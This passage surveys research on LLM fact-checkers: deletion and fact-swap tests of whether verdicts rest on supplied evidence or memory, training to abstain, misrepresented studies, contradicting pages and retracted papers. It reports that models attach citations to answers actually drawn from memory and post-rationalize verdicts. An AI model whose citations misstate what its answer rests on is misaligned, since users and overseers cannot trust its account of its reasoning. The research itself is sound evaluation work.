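Ideal offset is harder to compare between models because it is not divided by the starting accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a starting accuracy of 48.62% on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, so its ideal offset would have been about 51 even if it had never changed a verdict.

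A model could also lose accuracy by switching from "supported" to "refuted", which would be guessing rather than abstaining. Such switches were rare, and the highest rate was 2.98%, for Llama 3.1 8B on SciFact.

### Results on four datasets

The table gives immediate sensitivity for four of the five models that Deng and colleagues tested without further training. Check-COVID pairs claims about COVID-19 with scientific sources.

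| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.91 | 62.84 | 75.08 | 66.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.15 | 76.26 | 73.70 | 70.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.95 | 73.56 | 79.74 | 68.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.79 | 47.72 | 37.14 | 44.72 |

No model scored close to 100. Llama depended least on its evidence, and it still judged about 47% of FEVER claims correctly after one deletion and 27% after four. High accuracy did not go with high dependence on the evidence. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini started with the highest accuracy of the four models (83.44%), but the deletions had a stronger effect on Gemini and Qwen, which started at about 77%.

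Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on memory than on the evidence. The later rounds of deletion support this better on FEVER than on SciFact. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SciFact fell from 83% to 31% after the first deletion and to below 1% by the fourth. If the model had remembered these findings from training, it should have done as well in the fourth round as in the first. The 31% more likely reflects evidence that the first deletion missed, since an abstract often gives a result once with numbers and again in its conclusion. However, a nearly empty abstract might also prompt a model to abstain whatever it remembers. On FEVER, the 19% that remained after four rounds is harder to explain without memory, and models remember facts from popular Wikipedia pages best.

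Leftover evidence is a problem on FEVER too. The procedure deletes the sentences that the model cited, but GPT-4o-mini's first citations covered only 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Annotators had looked only for enough evidence to settle each claim, so other sentences that would settle it may be unmarked. A model can therefore do badly on immediate sensitivity because its citations were incomplete, as well as because it used its memory.

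In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed pieces of evidence, some smaller than a sentence, and asked people whether each missing piece was important for checking the claim. The models they tested were smaller systems trained for fact-checking. These detected that something was missing 63% of the time when it was a date, but only 21% of the time when it was an adverbial modifier, a phrase that says how or under what conditions something happened. Such phrases often decide whether a scientific claim goes too far, and a test that deletes only whole sentences does not show whether a model can detect when one is missing.

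### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

If a model gives the same verdict after the evidence is deleted, it can reach that verdict without the evidence, but it may still have used the evidence when it was present. Similarly, a person who already knows that Queen formed in London can read the evidence carefully, yet would give the same answer without it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model answers from the supplied passages or from memory. They pick a number, often a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false number, and its memory if it repeats the original.

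By this test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered from memory least often, 1.2% of the time. The rate rose to 13.3% for the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and was highest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 15.7%.

Results for Qwen2.5-7B help explain why these rates are far lower than the share of verdicts that survive deletion. The model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of these. A deletion test would probably have counted many of the 191 as independent of the evidence, even though the model took the number from the passage when the passage contradicted its memory. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but this pattern is a reason not to read FAE scores as the share of verdicts that come from memory.

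The size of the change also affects the result. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably sensible. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the altered value but also included the one learned in training and a warning that the source looked wrong. Small procedural errors can also distort the results. The researchers at first edited the passages but not their titles, so the true year could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

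Citations did not distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. Every model above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to at least 89% of its answers from memory, even though the passages now gave a different number. This was about as often as for answers based on the passages. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the answer did no better than chance at finding the answers from memory.

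### Training a model to abstain when the evidence is gone

Deng and colleagues propose a training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), to make verdicts depend more on evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict the correct label for claims paired with their evidence. None of the training examples lack evidence, so the training does not discourage the model from giving a verdict without it.

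REAL uses every claim twice. The first example contains the full text, and the target is the correct label with its evidence. The second contains the same text without the evidence sentences, and the target is NEI with no citation. The training minimises

L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S without E\*)

where c is the claim, S the supplied sentences, l\* the correct label, E\* the evidence for it and ∅ an empty list of citations. Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the target. A model that answers "supported" to both examples does well on the first term and badly on the second.

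If other evidence remains in the text, the second example teaches the model to abstain when it shouldn't. The researchers therefore had three language models search each text for further evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them picked. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning: immediate sensitivity | REAL: accuracy | REAL: immediate sensitivity |
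|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18% | 10.75 | 95.66% | 99.06 |
| SciFact | 90.04% | 9.77 | 89.39% | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45% | 3.92 | 74.86% | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91% | 9.24 | 88.90% | 92.64 |

Accuracy on FEVER doesn't show how much each version depends on its evidence. The two are almost equally accurate, with a slight edge for the ordinary version, which still gets about 86% of claims right after four rounds of evidence deletion.

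On Climate-FEVER, REAL's accuracy is 74.86%, which is higher than that of any untrained model but almost ten points below ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence in this dataset consists of isolated sentences from several Wikipedia articles, so a model that has learned to abstain when evidence is weak may often abstain. Every abstention counts as an error, because the test includes no claims labelled NEI. REAL also loses some accuracy on Check-COVID, though the table doesn't show this. A version trained with the extra evidence sentences but without the deletions scored 91.08%, about two points more than REAL.

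Excluding NEI claims may also make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it is. The ordinary model saw only "supported" and "refuted" in training, so its low sensitivity may show that it had stopped using the third label, more than that it relied on memory over evidence. Its accuracy after the deletions doesn't measure memory alone, since a model forced to choose between two labels can also use clues in the claim's wording. A fairer comparison would include genuine NEI claims in the ordinary training. REAL trains on almost the same deletions that FAE uses as a test, so a high score is unsurprising. The behaviour also carried over to three datasets the model had not trained on, which is more impressive.

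Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They asked questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in a paper so that it supported a different answer. A model can follow the changed paper without abstaining. They compared a small Qwen model before training with versions trained on answers alone, by distillation (in which a larger model guides the small model's own attempts), and by distillation on pairs of papers that support different answers.

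| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, changed paper | Kept the old answer | Abstained correctly after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

("Kept the old answer" counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper.)

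Distillation made the model more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to changes in them. After training, it more often kept its original answer when the paper changed. The increase was about 5 percentage points where its preference for that answer had been weakest before training and about 20 points where it had been strongest, which suggests that memory is a cause. Pairing the papers restored much of the lost responsiveness. Training on answers alone, the closest match to ordinary fine-tuning, had only a slight effect. This suggests that the much larger collapse on FEVER came largely from the missing NEI label, though the tasks and models also differ.

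Developers can also leave the model unchanged and apply fixed rules to its output. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the model had also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program could change the verdict to "not enough information" (NEI). In a test where the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly answered NEI on 34 claims, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules had overturned a firm verdict on the other 18. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points. The rules also cannot detect post-rationalization, because a model can answer from memory and then mark a passage that agrees.

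### Signs of memory in the hidden states

Deng and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for a sign that it falls back on memory as evidence disappears. They recorded the final layer's hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its verdict. They did this with the full evidence (h₀), after each round of deletion (hᵣ), and with no document and an instruction to use general knowledge (hₖ). They then calculated

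drift = cos(hᵣ − h₀, hₖ − h₀)

The cosine is 1 if the deletions move the state in exactly the direction of the memory-only state, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

In the untrained model, drift rose with each round on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. On SciFact, it rose from 0.427 to 0.456, while drift in the model trained with REAL stayed at about 0.430. By the second round, the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped on FEVER and Check-COVID. They overlapped on Climate-FEVER, where both models were closer to the memory-only state.

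This fits the idea that the model reverts to memory, but the shrinking document may be a simpler explanation for part of it. The memory-only prompt has no document, so each deletion makes the other prompt more like it, whatever the model relies on. The flat line for REAL doesn't rule this out. When a model answers NEI and cites nothing, the software has nothing more to delete, so the next prompt is identical and the hidden state should stay the same. Comparing both models on the same shortened texts would remove this difference between their prompts.

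### Whether a checker should ignore what it knows

When the question is whether a study supports a claim, as in the example of the tamsel tea trial, the verdict should not depend on what the model learned in training about the claim's truth. A model that relied on that knowledge would approve a citation to the wrong paper whenever the claim happened to be true.

A checker that bases its verdict on supplied evidence still needs background knowledge. If a claim says that a trial took place in Europe and the paper says only that the patients attended a hospital in Vienna, the checker must know where Vienna is. Medical papers assume much knowledge of this kind, including synonyms, units and drug names. Training a model to abstain whenever no sentence states the claim directly could make it reject sound inferences that rely on such knowledge. FAE would not detect this problem, because it counts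 any firm verdict after the deletions as a failure, even when the remaining text and basic geography settle the claim.

Ignoring what it remembers can make a model worse at judging whether a claim is true. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims in three ways. It got 51 right from the claim alone, 55 with the annotators' evidence, and only 24 with passages from a simple word-matching search. This newer model had the opposite fault to the one FAE tests for, since it abandoned correct verdicts when the passages were poor. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may have been reasonable, because NEI fairly describes passages that do not settle a claim, even if AVeriTeC's label is "refuted". Some of the 51 correct verdicts may also have come from remembered fact-checks, which would not help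 with a new claim.

When a model's memory and the supplied evidence disagree, the checker should choose between them based on how often each is right. Suppose every claim is either true or false, memory is right 80% of the time, the evidence supports the correct verdict 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of claims. The evidence is right in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of these disagreements, so the checker should follow it. If the evidence supported the correct verdict only 70% of the time, it would be right in only 37% of the disagreements, and the checker should follow its memory.

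Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test around such disagreements. They measure a correction rate, the share of wrong memory-only verdicts that a model puts right when given accurate evidence, and a persistence rate, the share of correct ones that it keeps when given false evidence. Their overall score is

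margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A checker that always followed its evidence would correct every error but keep none of its correct verdicts, for a margin of 0. One that always followed its memory would also score 0. The first would be perfect by FAE's standard, but Sun and colleagues want a checker that can tell good evidence from bad.

The seven models Sun and colleagues tested were not very good at keeping correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones when given evidence. On claims where a model had given the same memory-only verdict every time, DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its correct verdicts and corrected 41% of its wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B, both figures were about 30%. Sun and colleagues also tried a method that asks for each verdict several times with and without the evidence, and uses the answer from memory only if those answers are stable enough compared with the ones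 given with evidence. With this method, Llama 3 8B was right on 65% of claims when the evidence was accurate and 59% when it was false. The method still fails when a model is consistently wrong.

Models may also rely on memory when they should rely on the supplied evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer on facts that vary over time or are open to dispute. Training data goes out of date on facts that vary over time, such as who holds an office or the current advice on a drug, so a recent and trustworthy source should normally override memory. A model has better reason to rely on memory when a search returns one weak page that contradicts something well established.

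A checker can report what the document supports, give a separate verdict from memory alone, and flag any disagreement for a person to look into. Models do not reliably do this unprompted. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, by supplying documents that contradicted correct answers the models had given without them. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

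## When the supplied study does not show what the claim says

A checker can rely only on the supplied study, read it closely and still get the verdict wrong, because a study can seem to support a claim that it never tested. False health claims often come with a citation to a real paper. The paper may be sound, and the person citing it may describe its main finding correctly, but the claim doesn't follow from that finding. To catch the error, the checker has to work out what test would support the claim and notice that the study didn't include it.

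### From infected cells to a cure for COVID-19

In a 2005 laboratory study, Vincent and colleagues infected a line of cells called Vero E6 with SARS-CoV, the virus that causes SARS, and then added chloroquine, a malaria drug. Concentrations as low as 0.1 to 1 micromolar halved the infection, and higher ones reduced it by up to 94%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people cited the study as proof that hydroxychloroquine, a related drug, cures COVID-19.

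Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, use this case to explain how people misrepresent a study. It comes from MISSCI, their earlier collection of 208 inaccurate health claims that each cite a real publication. Every claim in MISSCI starts from something true, which they call the accurate premise. Here it is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. Between this premise and the claim are three reasoning gaps, and a reader who accepts the claim has to fill each of them with an unstated assumption:

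| What the study tested | What the claim is about | Assumption needed | Type of fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cells in a dish | patients | a drug that works in cells works in the whole body | composition |
| chloroquine | hydroxychloroquine | the two drugs have the same effect | false equivalence |
| SARS-CoV | SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19 | the two viruses respond in the same way | false equivalence |

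MISSCI sorts such assumptions into nine types. The others include hasty generalisation (relying on a very small sample), biased sample, causal simplification (such as treating a correlation as a cause) and exclusion (leaving out contrary evidence). The list of gaps for a claim may be incomplete. A careful reader could add a fourth gap here, because Vincent and colleagues added chloroquine immediately after the virus had attached to the cells, whereas patients usually seek treatment days after infection.

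A gap between a study and a claim can be hard to find because no sentence in the paper mentions it. Glockner and colleagues tried to match each point that professional fact-checkers had made about a study with a passage in that study, and succeeded for 77% of the points. About 42% of the remaining points were about something the study lacked. For instance, one fact-checker objected that a study of masks had no comparison group without masks. Researchers rarely list every comparison they did not make, so a checker that looks only for sentences contradicting the claim will miss such problems.

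### The same false claims with and without the study

MissciPlus adds passages from the cited papers to MISSCI, and its test set has 84 false claims. For comparison, Glockner and colleagues took 100 true health claims from two other datasets. They asked four models to judge all the claims from memory, and then again with relevant passages in the prompt. Annotators had already chosen the passages for the false claims, so the models did not have to search for them.

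The table gives the share of claims that each model called true.

| Model | False claims, memory only | False claims, with passages | True claims, memory only | True claims, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

The passages made every model more likely to call a claim true, whether it was true or not. For GPT-4, this increase was far larger for false claims than for true ones. When answering from memory, GPT-4 was 46 percentage points more likely to call a true claim true than a false one. With the passages, the difference fell to 28 points. Llama 3's difference fell from 60 points to 36, and GPT-3.5's from 46 to 39. Llama 2 improved slightly, but only because its verdicts from memory were so poor. It had called all of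 the false claims and 69% of the true ones false.

The models probably did well from memory partly because their training data included articles that fact-checkers had published about these claims. But when the models were given a real study that seemed to agree with a claim, they often no longer gave the correct verdict. GPT-4 labeled 68% of the false claims as false from memory and 34% with the passages.

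The wording of the memory prompt also affected the verdicts. When Glockner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a fact-checking article instead of just giving a verdict, it no longer called any false claim true, but it called 23% of the true claims false, up from 7%. Most published fact-checks debunk something, so asking for one may make a model more likely to answer "false".

Smaller models trained for scientific fact-checking had the same weakness. They were right on 82% to 91% of claims in the datasets they had trained on, but labelled 37% to 56% of the MissciPlus claims "supported". Passages that exposed a gap in the reasoning without reporting the main finding made the models more likely to answer NEI (not enough information), much as irrelevant passages did. The models apparently treated "the experiments used cell cultures" as off topic, even though it was the reason to doubt the claim.

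Telling a model to look for fallacies is not a simple remedy. In preliminary tests, the language models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. They also had trouble finding the right fallacy. With the relevant passages and descriptions of the nine types, GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one of the annotated gaps for 50% of the false claims at best. Its best result was 62% when it read short paraphrases based on the fact-checkers' articles instead of the original scientific text. (Another model decided whether the gaps matched, and it was right about 80% of the time.)

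### Newer models and a more detailed prompt

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave the same 84 false claims to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The models read either the selected passages or the full study, then chose between "correct", "incorrect" and NEI. Each model was given one of two prompts at a time. The short prompt was based on MissciPlus's. The detailed prompt told the model to summarise the study's methods and findings, work out exactly what the claim asserts, and look for anything in the study that the claim contradicts, distorts or exaggerates before giving a verdict.

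Ghafoor and colleagues ran each test three times. The table gives the average percentage of claims that received each label. Some rows add up to less than 100% because a model did not always return a usable answer.

| Model | Evidence and prompt | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | memory only | 7.5 | 84.9 | 7.5 |
| | passages, short | 18.7 | 42.5 | 38.1 |
| | passages, detailed | 19.1 | 69.1 | 11.9 |
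| | full study, short | 20.6 | 32.5 | 46.8 |
| | full study, detailed | 15.9 | 74.6 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | memory only | 12.7 | 76.6 | 9.5 |
| | passages, short | 48.8 | 34.5 | 16.7 |
| | passages, detailed | 26.6 | 48.0 | 21.8 |
| | full study, short | 32.1 | 19.8 | 45.6 |
| | full study, detailed | 38.6 | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | memory only | 4.8 | 82.1 | 8.3 |
| | passages, short | 27.8 | 31.8 | 40.5 |
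| | passages, detailed | 19.8 | 77.0 | 3.2 |
| | full study, short | 30.6 | 39.7 | 29.8 |
| | full study, detailed | 23.8 | 73.4 | 2.8 |

With the full study, the detailed prompt raised GPT-5's share of "incorrect" verdicts from 32.54% to 74.60%. Of those 42 percentage points, 37 came from claims that GPT-5 had labelled NEI with the short prompt. The share it called "correct", the more dangerous mistake, fell by only 5 points. Opus 4.7, when given full studies, called more false claims "correct" with the detailed prompt than with the short one.

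All three models did best from memory, as in MissciPlus. Leakage is again a likely reason, because the fact-checkers' reviews are on the public web. Ghafoor and colleagues also tested the models on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 answered "incorrect" 70% of the time and Qwen 80%. Ten claims are too few to show how much the models relied on remembered reviews.

Repeating the question would not have exposed many of the errors. When given the full study and the detailed prompt, Opus 4.7 endorsed more than a third of the false claims, and it gave the same verdict on each study in all three runs.

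The test's largest weakness is that it contains no true claims. A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%, as Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge. The detailed prompt mentions distortion and exaggeration, so it may have made the models more suspicious of every claim. Earlier models found fallacies in true claims at a high rate, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

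### Whether "not enough information" is an error

The two tests score NEI differently. Glockner and colleagues count any label except "supported" as a rejection of the false claim, while Ghafoor and colleagues expect "incorrect". The choice changes how much the detailed prompt appears to help. These are the results for full studies:

| Model | "Incorrect" only, short prompt | "Incorrect" only, detailed prompt | "Incorrect" or NEI, short prompt | "Incorrect" or NEI, detailed prompt |
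|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 75% | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 73% | 69% | 76% |

The detailed prompt more than doubled the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 under the stricter count. Under the more lenient count, it raised GPT-5's score a little and lowered Opus 4.7's slightly.

In the chloroquine case, NEI is a reasonable label if the question is whether the study settles the claim. The 2005 experiment has no results on COVID-19 patients, so it neither proves nor disproves that hydroxychloroquine cures them. An annotator following SciFact's rules would probably choose NEI. But the claim does not represent the study fairly, so if that is the question, "incorrect" is the better label.

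The detailed prompt mixes these questions. It defines an "incorrect" claim as one that "misrepresents or contradicts the study's findings", and reserves NEI for cases where the study lacks adequate evidence to support or refute the claim. The hydroxychloroquine claim meets both definitions, so a model that chooses NEI has followed the prompt but is scored as having failed.

The difference between "incorrect" and NEI matters more to some users than to others. For an editor checking a manuscript's references, both mean that the citation does not support the claim, so the lenient count is more useful. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know more than that one paper leaves the question open, because other research may have settled it. A clearer prompt would ask separately whether the study supports the claim, whether the claim misdescribes the study, and whether the wider evidence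 supports the claim.

### Do the models find the same faults as experts?

A model can reject a false claim for a bad reason, so Ghafoor and colleagues compared the models' explanations with reviews by Health Feedback, a group of scientists and editors who check health claims. They looked only at "incorrect" verdicts based on full studies and the detailed prompt. GPT-5 divided each explanation into the study's context, its findings, the fault in the claim and the type of fallacy. An explanation matched the experts' if at least one fault it found in the claim had the same fallacy type and a similar meaning to one the experts found.

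GPT-5 gave a matching explanation for 27 of the 84 claims, Qwen for 13 and Opus 4.7 for 7. Wrong verdicts lower these counts, because a model that accepted a claim had no explanation to compare.

A fault that the experts did not mention may still be real. In one hydroxychloroquine case, the experts' review objected only to a hasty generalisation, while a model also pointed out that the claim left out relevant evidence. Ghafoor and colleagues accepted additional faults if they had a basis in the study, concerned the claim and were enough to justify rejecting it. Counting these along with the faults that matched the experts', they accepted 82% of the faults GPT-5 reported, 87% of Opus 4.7's and 80% of Qwen's.

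These acceptance rates may be too high. The same three models that wrote the explanations also judged their relevance and sufficiency, and they were told to assume that the content of each explanation was valid. One of the researchers had checked that content against the study by hand, knowing which model had written it. The low match with experts, on the other hand, may make the models look worse than they are, because the fallacy types overlap and the models often disagreed with each other about which one applied. An editor can use a model's observation that a study tested only cells, even if the model and the experts name the fallacy differently.

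### When a document contradicts a correct answer

In MissciPlus, the supplied study is trustworthy and the claim distorts it, but in other cases the document itself contains the wrong answer. In an early experiment on this problem, *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, Zuccon and Koopman (2023) asked ChatGPT 100 health questions, such as whether apple cider vinegar works for ear infections. It answered 80% correctly from the question alone. For 35 of the questions, they then added web pages to the prompt, one at a time, with up to three in favour of the treatment and three against. Accuracy with a page in the prompt was 63%.

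When a page changed ChatGPT's answer, the new answer was usually wrong, although the prompt told it to consider its own knowledge as well. About half of its errors with a page were on questions it had also got wrong without one. The drop in accuracy from 80% to 63% doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary web search, because the two figures cover different sets of questions and the researchers deliberately included pages on both sides.

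Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, built a larger test from the same series of health questions, which comes from a research competition for search engines. The test has 920 pairs of web pages, and the two pages in each pair give opposite answers to one of 81 yes-or-no questions. A page counts as correct if its answer agrees with the scientific evidence that experts found. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model could reach that accuracy by always answering "no".

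| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with additional medical training. A wrong page misled it on 32% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory, compared with 59% for the original Llama. The training also made its confidence more informative. Asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, both models answered "no" from memory, with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.72. After reading a page claiming that phones cause cancer, Meditron still answered "no" but its probability fell to 0.59, while Llama switched to "yes" with a probability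 of 0.87.

Llama did worse with a correct page than with no page. The pages averaged 2,347 words, and both models did best with short ones, so Llama may have had trouble finding the answer. GPT-4o was almost perfect with a single correct page, but when it had both a correct and an incorrect page, putting the incorrect one first lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

The low scores with an incorrect page are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that followed this instruction perfectly would score 0%. GPT-4o's 64.5% therefore means that it often gave the scientifically correct answer despite its instructions. This behaviour raises a model's score on HealthContradict, whereas the evidence-deletion test by Deng and colleagues favours verdicts that depend on the supplied text. A model cannot do well on both unless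 the prompt makes clear whether it should judge if the claim is true or if the supplied text supports it.

A "correct" page may also lack good evidence. In one example, the question is whether coffee can help people lose weight, and the correct page only asserts that green coffee "is also known to be useful for weight loss". The answer is instead based on a separate meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), which concluded that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. A model that agrees with the page gets the right answer, but a careful reader of the page alone would have little reason to believe it.

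### Studies that journals have withdrawn

A journal may also retract a study after discovering a serious problem, such as fabricated data, but old copies often remain online without a warning. A checker given one of these copies may find that it fully supports the claim and have no way to tell from the text that the study was retracted.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had raised other concerns. They asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

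The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, without giving it the papers. The model gave an at least partly positive answer about two-thirds of the time and called a claim false only 1.1% of the time. For example, it accepted that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species, although the only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about well-known controversies. It consistently doubted five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

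A retraction does not prove that a claim is false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing ethical approval, and other studies may support the same finding. Thelwall and colleagues left out claims from papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, but they could not check whether most of the 61 claims were true. The two-thirds figure therefore shows how rarely the model's output included a warning that a claim had lost its support, and is not an error rate.

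Asking a model directly about a paper's status helps little if the model cannot look it up. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 prominent papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended. GPT OSS 120B labeled 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. The models' explanations often noted that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the prompt rather than on information from training. When the word "RETRACTED" appeared in the title of a full paper, the models detected it in eight of nine cases.

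The models rarely misidentified papers as retracted, but they reported errors in sound papers far too often. When Thelwall asked whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal. A manual check of 30 papers found that some of the reported errors were wrong or trivial, and only two seemed plausible enough to be serious. A checker's own search for errors therefore cannot replace a missing retraction notice.

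Finding the right paper can increase the risk that a model relies on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports answers to 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low number may be due more to failing to find the papers than to caution about them.

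Newer systems still make mistakes. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine AI tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers for eight, while the specialised research tools gave no fully correct answers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which chatbots began to call papers "worth double-checking" instead of saying whether they were retracted. Metze, one of the researchers, considered such answers useless in practice.

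Software can look up a paper's status in public records kept by Retraction Watch and Crossref before the model reads it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes using the same records to score AI research systems:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

A system that cites ten papers in support of its claims, two of them retracted, scores 0.8 if it gives no warning and 1 if it explains the problem with both. The score does not measure whether the other eight papers support the claims.

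### One sound study and the rest of the evidence

A claim can match its study exactly, with the same drug, patients and outcome, and still be false, even if nobody made a mistake or committed fraud. Chance can produce a positive result, as it did in the tamsel tea trial. How likely the claim is to be false depends partly on how plausible it was before the study.

Imagine 1,000 proposed treatments, of which 5% work. Researchers test each in one study. The studies have 80% power, meaning that they detect a working treatment 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 50 treatments that work, 40 get a positive result. Of the 950 that don't, 47.5 get one on average. The probability that a treatment with a positive result works is therefore

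40 / (40 + 47.5) = 0.457

or about 46%. A single positive study has made the claim roughly nine times as probable as before, but the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. A model that reads the study and answers "supported" has described the study correctly. If it answers "true", it will be wrong more than half the time on such claims.

The same calculation gives very different results for other starting probabilities, or if a second independent study of the same quality is also positive:

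| Probability before any study | After one positive study | After two positive studies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% |

If the second study is negative instead, a claim that started with a 5% probability of being true falls from 46% to about 15%. A checker that has only the positive study cannot take the negative result into account.

Selective publication makes a lone positive study even weaker evidence. Suppose five teams independently test a treatment that had a 5% chance of working, and journals publish only positive results. If the treatment doesn't work, there is a 23% chance that at least one team gets a positive result. A reader who learns only that some team succeeded should put the probability that the treatment works at about 19%. If only one team had tested it, the probability would be 46%, but the published paper may look the same.

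A model's training can partly make up for the missing studies. If its training text included many discussions of hydroxychloroquine, its verdict from memory roughly reflects some of the wider evidence. This may be one reason models did better on MissciPlus from memory than when given the cited study. The study added information, but the models seem to have given it too much weight relative to what they had learned in training.

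Supplying more studies is a better solution in principle, if the model can combine them correctly. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, gave ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash five full trials of a type of heart-failure drug. They asked for a meta-analysis and compared the results with a published one, then did the same for a type of lung-cancer drug. The models wrote plausible medical text but made errors extracting and processing numbers, and their methods were inconsistent.

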